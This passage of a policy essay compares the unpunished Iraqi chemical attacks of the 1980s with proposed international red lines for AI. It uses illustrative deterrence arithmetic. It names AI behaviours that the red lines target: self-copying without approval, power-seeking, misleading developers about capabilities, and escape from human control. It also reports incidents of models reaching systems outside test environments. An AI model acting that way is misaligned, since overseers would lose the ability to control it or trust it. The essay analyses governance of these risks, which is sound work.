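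The accusations became more serious on November 3, when the *New York Times* reported that Israel had told the United States that Iran was considering using chemical weapons against its enemies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran may use chemical weapons, Israel warns US, but officials doubt intelligence*, Israeli intelligence officers believed that Iran was making rapid progress on mounting chemical weapons on missiles. Some American officials were alarmed, but others suspected that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to draw President Trump back into the war. Gulf governments also questioned the claims, and Israel made no special preparations at home, according to Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons* (2026).

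The next morning a senior Israeli defence official said that Iran had no chemical capability that threatened Israel "at this point" (Yehoshua, 2026, *Iran has no chemical capability threatening Israel, defense official says*). Later that month the head of Mossad, Israel's spy agency, took the warning to Washington while pressing for renewed attacks. *Trump weighs strikes on Iran as Israel warns of chemical weapons* (Ravid, 2026) describes Israeli claims that Iran had increased its research and carried out tests. American and Israeli officials told Ravid that Iran had expanded its work but could not yet mount a chemical attack. One senior American official felt the Israeli case was "driven by an agenda". Trump nevertheless said on television that there was an "indication that Iran is looking at gases".

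Iran denied all the charges, and its foreign ministry compared them to the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion (Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects US Claims Of Developing Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2026)). A deputy foreign minister said that more than 16 countries had helped supply Iraq's programme and that some of them were now accusing Iran (Islamic Invitation Turkey's *Gharibabadi* (2026)). Araghchi called Iran a victim of "chemical weapons supplied by West Germany" (quoted in DeCamp's *Iran's Araghchi Slams Israel Over Chemical Weapons Claims* (2026)). That overstates the case, since Iraq bought ingredients and equipment abroad but made the gas itself. On 1 December, Press TV's *Iran urges international community to compel Israel to join WMD prohibition treaties* (2026) reported that Iran had again demanded that other governments make Israel join the CWC.

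Having been a victim of chemical weapons does not show that Iran has no programme now, and Iran did not acknowledge its wartime programme to the other CWC members until 1998, ten years after the war. But the Israeli claims rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine, and they came from a government that was calling for war. The American accusation over Halabja in 1988 had the same weakness. This time, officials who have seen the intelligence disagree in public about what it means, so the larger claims should be treated with caution. It seems likely that Iran has done some research on incapacitating drugs, but the claim that it planned to put gas on missiles is much less well supported.

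A challenge inspection would be the obvious way to find out more. The United States, as a party to the treaty, could request one, but Israel cannot because it never ratified the treaty. Inspectors would enter a country under threat of attack, and Iran might argue that they would help its enemies choose targets.

The OPCW is also short of money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that in November 2026 it lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reported in October that the United States had separately halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said it would pause operational activities in December, and it may have to suspend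 destroying Assad's remaining weapons in Syria.

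## What the unpunished attacks imply for AI red lines

Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW while it was removing Syria's declared chemicals, later signed a call for governments to agree on international red lines for AI. The call's organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) as evidence that states can agree on such limits. But governments had already agreed to ban the use of gas when Iraq used it, and the states able to punish Iraq chose not to, even after experts confirmed the breach.

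### The proposals

In March 2024 AI scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere proposed five red lines through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
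- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The scientists also outlined how to enforce these lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size so they knew what existed on their territory. International auditors would check whether each country's rules met a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

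The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The organisers give examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that people cannot shut down, but they endorse no particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

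*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes red lines that restrict what people may do with AI from those that restrict what an AI system may do. For example, a ban on mass surveillance limits the people who operate a system, even if the system is capable of it. A ban on self-copying requires developers to build systems that never copy themselves without approval, even if a user asks them to.

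To enforce red lines, the organisers of the Global Call suggest a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National governments would impose "severe penalties" for violations within their jurisdictions. The organisers do not say what should happen if a government protects its own company or crosses a red line itself.

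### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for by the end of the year. They came closest in September, when leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. It did not mention penalties. Neither the United States nor China was on the published list of signatories.

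The day after the call appeared, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). A week later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Under one control, which comes close to a red line, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

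Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to hold a board review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

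Other governments continued without Washington. On 9 November six of them and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, and compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His deadline is almost a year later than the one in the Global Call.

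Few of the existing commitments are legally binding:

| Commitment | Legally binding? | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's bans, for example on social scoring and subliminal manipulation | Yes, in the European Union | Regulators and courts in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights | Yes, for states that ratify it | Mainly each state, through its own laws |
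| UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance (2021) | No | Nobody |
| US–Chinese understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons (2024) | No | Only the two governments |
| Companies' promise in Seoul to set limits on severe risks (2024) | No | The companies |
| White House accord (2026) | No | Company boards, advised by auditors the companies hire |
| Paris declaration (2026) | No | National authorities, where they already have the power |

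The EU act and the Council of Europe convention largely exclude military uses of AI. Ministers and UN officials were still calling in September for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). None of these commitments provides for other countries to punish a major AI power that crosses a red line.

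### What a breach cost Iraq

A simple formula helps to show why confirming Iraq's use of gas did so little to stop it:

**Expected cost of a violation = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance that capable states punish × loss they impose**

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. A government that decides only by this calculation will break the rule if its expected gain is larger than the result.

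The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that Iraq in 1986 faced a 95 per cent chance of detection, a 95 per cent chance of attribution and a 2 per cent chance of punishment, and that a serious penalty would mean a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 100, or about 1.8 units.

Even if better detectors, faster laboratories and unlimited access for inspectors had made verification perfect, the first two chances would have risen to 100 per cent and the expected penalty to only 2 units. With the imperfect verification that existed, a 50 per cent chance of punishment would have raised the expected penalty to about 45 units.

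If the penalty had been the loss of the $1.3 billion in credits and loan guarantees that the Senate voted to cut off in 1988, Iraq's expected cost would have been about $23 million. Perfect verification would have added less than $3 million. Neither sum would have mattered to Iraq's leaders, because they thought gas was helping to save them from losing the war.

Nobody knows the probabilities, but the result does not depend on the exact figures. UN specialists had already named Iraq as the attacker, so detection and attribution had little room to improve. The CIA judged in 1986 that Iraq had suffered very little political harm.

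The formula leaves out the small penalty of attribution itself, since Iraq disliked being named even when no punishment followed. It also leaves out how the chance of punishment and the size of the loss affected each other. A total arms embargo would have hurt Iraq far more than losing farm credits, but it might also have lost Iraq the war, which the governments able to impose it most wanted to avoid. Threatening a heavier penalty could therefore have made punishment less likely and left the expected loss about the same.

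### An AI breach that is hard to see

In an AI case, detection could be much less certain. Suppose a company in a powerful country lets an AI system develop a more capable successor without human approval, which would cross the first IDAIS line. The work takes place inside the company's data centres and injures nobody at first. Outsiders might have a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. If they do, the company might say that its staff approved each step, or that somebody stole the model and ran it elsewhere, so the chance of attribution might be 60 per cent. Its government values the company, so the chance of punishment might be 10 per cent.

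| Invented case | Detection | Attribution | Punishment | Expected cost, if the loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 1986 | 95% | 95% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Iraq with perfect verification | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Iraq with likely punishment | 95% | 95% | 50% | 45.1 |
| AI breach | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.8 |
| AI breach with good verification | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8.1 |
| AI breach with likely punishment | 30% | 60% | 50% | 9.0 |
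| AI breach with both | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5 |

The expected penalty for the AI breach starts out as low as Iraq's, but for different reasons. Good verification more than quadruples it, and making punishment likely multiplies it by five. If the company expects to gain 20 units, only the two improvements together will deter it. Verification therefore deserves much more effort in AI than it would have in the Iran–Iraq war. It would still achieve little if the chance of punishment were as low as Iraq's 2 per cent, because the expected penalty would then be only 1.6 units even with good verification.

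Compliance with AI red lines may also be hard to verify well. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, points out that inspectors could count and destroy chemical stockpiles, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. Some of the proposed lines are also vague. "Power-seeking", an example from the article on the OECD's site, might or might not include an AI system that acquires more computing power for a task its user has set. Self-copying is easier to define. The article also casts doubt on whether developers can yet prove their systems will stay within any line, because they cannot fully explain how the systems work and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. A system that breached the fifth IDAIS line by misleading its developers about its abilities would also make other breaches harder to detect.

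Not every breach results from a decision. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which AI models reached systems outside their test environments. A penalty can make a company more careful about such accidents, but it cannot deter the model as it might deter a government.

### Where the comparison fits

Campaigners and scientists who propose AI red lines mostly discuss how to define them and check that developers respect them. They also call for enforcement, but say less about whether a government would punish a company or country it wanted to succeed. Applying Iraq's case to that question means drawing an inference from chemical weapons, a very different technology.

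Governments have reasons to protect their own AI companies. Trump told the General Assembly that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could become favoured parties, as Iraq was, if Washington feared that punishing them would help China. Beijing would have the same reason to spare a Chinese company. Allies that depend on American or Chinese AI might also keep quiet, much as Iraq's lenders had reason to want it to survive.

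The White House accord is some evidence of this reluctance. After what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, the federal government asked the companies to police themselves. But unlike Iraq's attacks, what the models had done broke no international rule. The companies had also disclosed incidents themselves, while Iraq usually denied its attacks.

Under the accord, companies also choose their own auditors. The Geneva Protocol had a similar weakness, since each party could decide for itself whether the ban still bound it. An auditor is more independent than a government judging its own conduct, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

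States that suffer from a tolerated breach may also arm themselves. Iran told the other CWC members that the Security Council's inaction had left it no choice but to seek a deterrent. A government that saw a rival gain from an unpunished AI breach might reach the same conclusion. It might also act faster, because Iran needed years to obtain chemicals and equipment, while a country with advanced AI companies might only have to lift a restriction.

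Iraq's case also suggests that controls need to come early, because export controls came only after Iraq had a working factory. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, it may be so easy to copy that recalling every copy is impossible. That favours the IDAIS proposal to register large training runs, since regulators would learn about a project before it was finished.

### Where it breaks down

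Iraq was a regional power, and the United States, the Soviet Union and France could have punished it without restricting themselves. AI red lines would have to bind the United States and China, the two countries most able to enforce them, which makes agreement harder and punishment less likely. According to the organisers of the Global Call, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The company was defending, against its own government, limits that appear on many lists of red lines.

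But two strong rivals can restrain each other. Iran could do little in return when Iraq gassed its troops, while the United States and China could each answer the other's breach of an AI red line with trade restrictions, cyberattacks or a breach of their own. A better comparison may be the European armies of the Second World War, which held large stocks of gas but did not use them on each other. This kind of deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing, so secret AI development would weaken it. Weaker countries would still depend on others for protection, as Iran did.

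Iraq's case is a poor guide to how well states would detect breaches of AI red lines. Gas attacks leave burned patients, contaminated soil and unexploded bombs. Some breaches, such as a cyberattack that shut down a power grid, would also leave clear evidence, though investigators might struggle to trace the attack. Others would leave only records that the developer could withhold or delete.

A single AI breach might also do far more harm than a single gas attack. The ban on chemical weapons survived years of Iraqi gas attacks, and governments later strengthened it. The article on the OECD's site argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, so developers should have to prove that a system is safe before releasing it. Penalties could still deter developers from skipping that proof. But if a single breach could cause an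 irreversible loss of control, punishment that deters developers only after several breaches would come too late.

The scale of the danger could also make governments more willing to act. Iraqi gas threatened Iranians and Kurds, not people in Washington, Moscow or Paris. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone start a pandemic, could harm its developer's own country and its allies. The Global Call's organisers argue that rival governments share an interest in preventing disasters that cross borders. This shared interest is the best reason to think some AI red lines would fare better than the gas ban did in the 1980s.

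That argument applies to some red lines much more than others. A government that used AI for mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons against an unpopular enemy, would mostly harm people whom other governments might not want to help, so Iraq's experience is a better guide to those cases. Even for dangers that everyone shares, governments would have to believe in the danger before it caused a disaster. Until then, a government could find it easier to decide that critics were exaggerating than to stop its leading company.

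Trabucco argues that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Gas helped Iraq, but most armies could manage without it, which made the Chemical Weapons Convention easier to accept. If AI becomes essential to armies, governments will find it much harder to give up. They might still accept a narrow red line, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because it would leave most military uses alone.

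### Independent attribution

The organisers of the Global Call want an impartial body to check compliance. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). A body with a duty to identify violators would have helped at some stages in the 1980s, but not at all of them.

The UN specialists might have named Iraq in 1984 instead of 1986 if they had had a wider mandate and access to Iraqi prisoners. A full team in Halabja in March 1988 could have examined soil and bomb fragments before Washington's accusation against Iran spread. The Council would then have found it harder to address resolution 612 to "both sides". A right to enter Iraq would have mattered even more in September 1988, because Iraq kept investigators away from the Kurdish areas.

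Governments did not punish Iraq even after UN specialists named it as the attacker in 1986 and 1987. Independent attribution would have made it harder for them to avoid blaming Iraq, but it probably would not have led them to punish it.

An AI inspection body would need access to training records, computer logs and the staff who worked on a system. It would also need its own budget and the right to choose what to inspect. Under the White House accord, auditors report to the company's board, so another country would have no automatic right to see what they found.

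### Decisions that no single power can block

Replacing the veto over penalties with a majority vote would probably have changed little for Iraq. No permanent member had to veto sanctions, because the Security Council never voted on any. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all had reasons to spare Iraq, and many smaller governments agreed with them.

In the Syrian war, by contrast, Russia could use its Security Council veto to protect Syria, but it could not stop the CWC's members from voting to let the OPCW identify those responsible. Majority voting helps when one powerful state protects a violator against the wishes of most others, but not when most governments want to protect the violator.

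If an American AI company crossed a red line, the United States might defend it alone or with the support of many countries that used the company's products. A majority of countries could still publish a finding or close their own markets, but they could not force Washington to shut down a system on American soil.

### Penalties that begin automatically

An automatic penalty takes effect unless governments act to stop it. Suppose the parties to the Geneva Protocol had promised in advance to stop supplying chemicals and new credit to any country that UN specialists named as a user of gas. The penalty would have begun in March 1986, when the specialists named Iraq, and Iraq's supporters would have had to vote openly to lift it, whereas in fact they only had to avoid proposing one.

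This remedy comes closest to fixing the problem that let Iraq escape punishment, but would not have fixed it completely. Iraq already had its factory, so losing credit would have hurt it more than losing chemicals. France or the Soviet Union might have ignored the promise. The US sanctions bills of 1988 took a similar approach, but the House version let the president avoid the costliest measures, which would have defeated much of the purpose.

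Automatic penalties would also lead states to fight over the finding that triggers them. If a UN finding that Iraq had used chemical weapons had automatically cut off its credit, its supporters would have had more reason to block the UN missions, narrow their mandates or blame Iran. A treaty with automatic penalties would therefore also need independent attribution of violations.

The nearest AI proposal is the IDAIS plan to make market access depend on an international audit. Under the plan as written, auditors would judge a country's regulations rather than individual breaches, but a treaty could apply the same idea to both. A small penalty may work better than a large one if governments are more likely to impose it. With good verification, a penalty of 30 units and a 60 per cent chance of punishment gives an expected loss of about 15 units, compared with 8 for a penalty of 100 units and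 a 10 per cent chance. The smaller penalty might be a suspension of sales of one AI model, and the larger a complete trade embargo.

States would have to agree on such penalties before a violation, and preferably before they knew which country would benefit from leniency. In 1975, when Iraq first ordered equipment for making gas, nobody could have known that Iraq would later seem a useful counterweight to a revolutionary Iran. Governments have less of this uncertainty about AI, because they already know which countries and companies lead. The United States would be voting on penalties that might soon apply to its own firms, and Trump has rejected international control of AI.

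### Helping the victims

Governments can also reduce the harm from a breach without punishing anyone. Iranian soldiers needed masks, protective suits and antidotes in 1983, and other countries could have supplied them without cutting off Iraq's weapons or loans. The equipment would have saved lives and made gas less useful, though it would not have stopped the attacks. Governments might have resisted even this. British policy in 1987 was to deny such equipment to both sides, and a government that feared an Iranian victory could object to anything that helped Iran's army.

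For AI, similar help could include repairs for software flaws, tools for detecting attacks, and vaccines or protective equipment against engineered diseases. This help could reduce the damage a hostile state or criminal group does with AI, and the gain it expects from attacking, even if the major powers never agreed on a penalty. It would do little against an AI system that had escaped human control.
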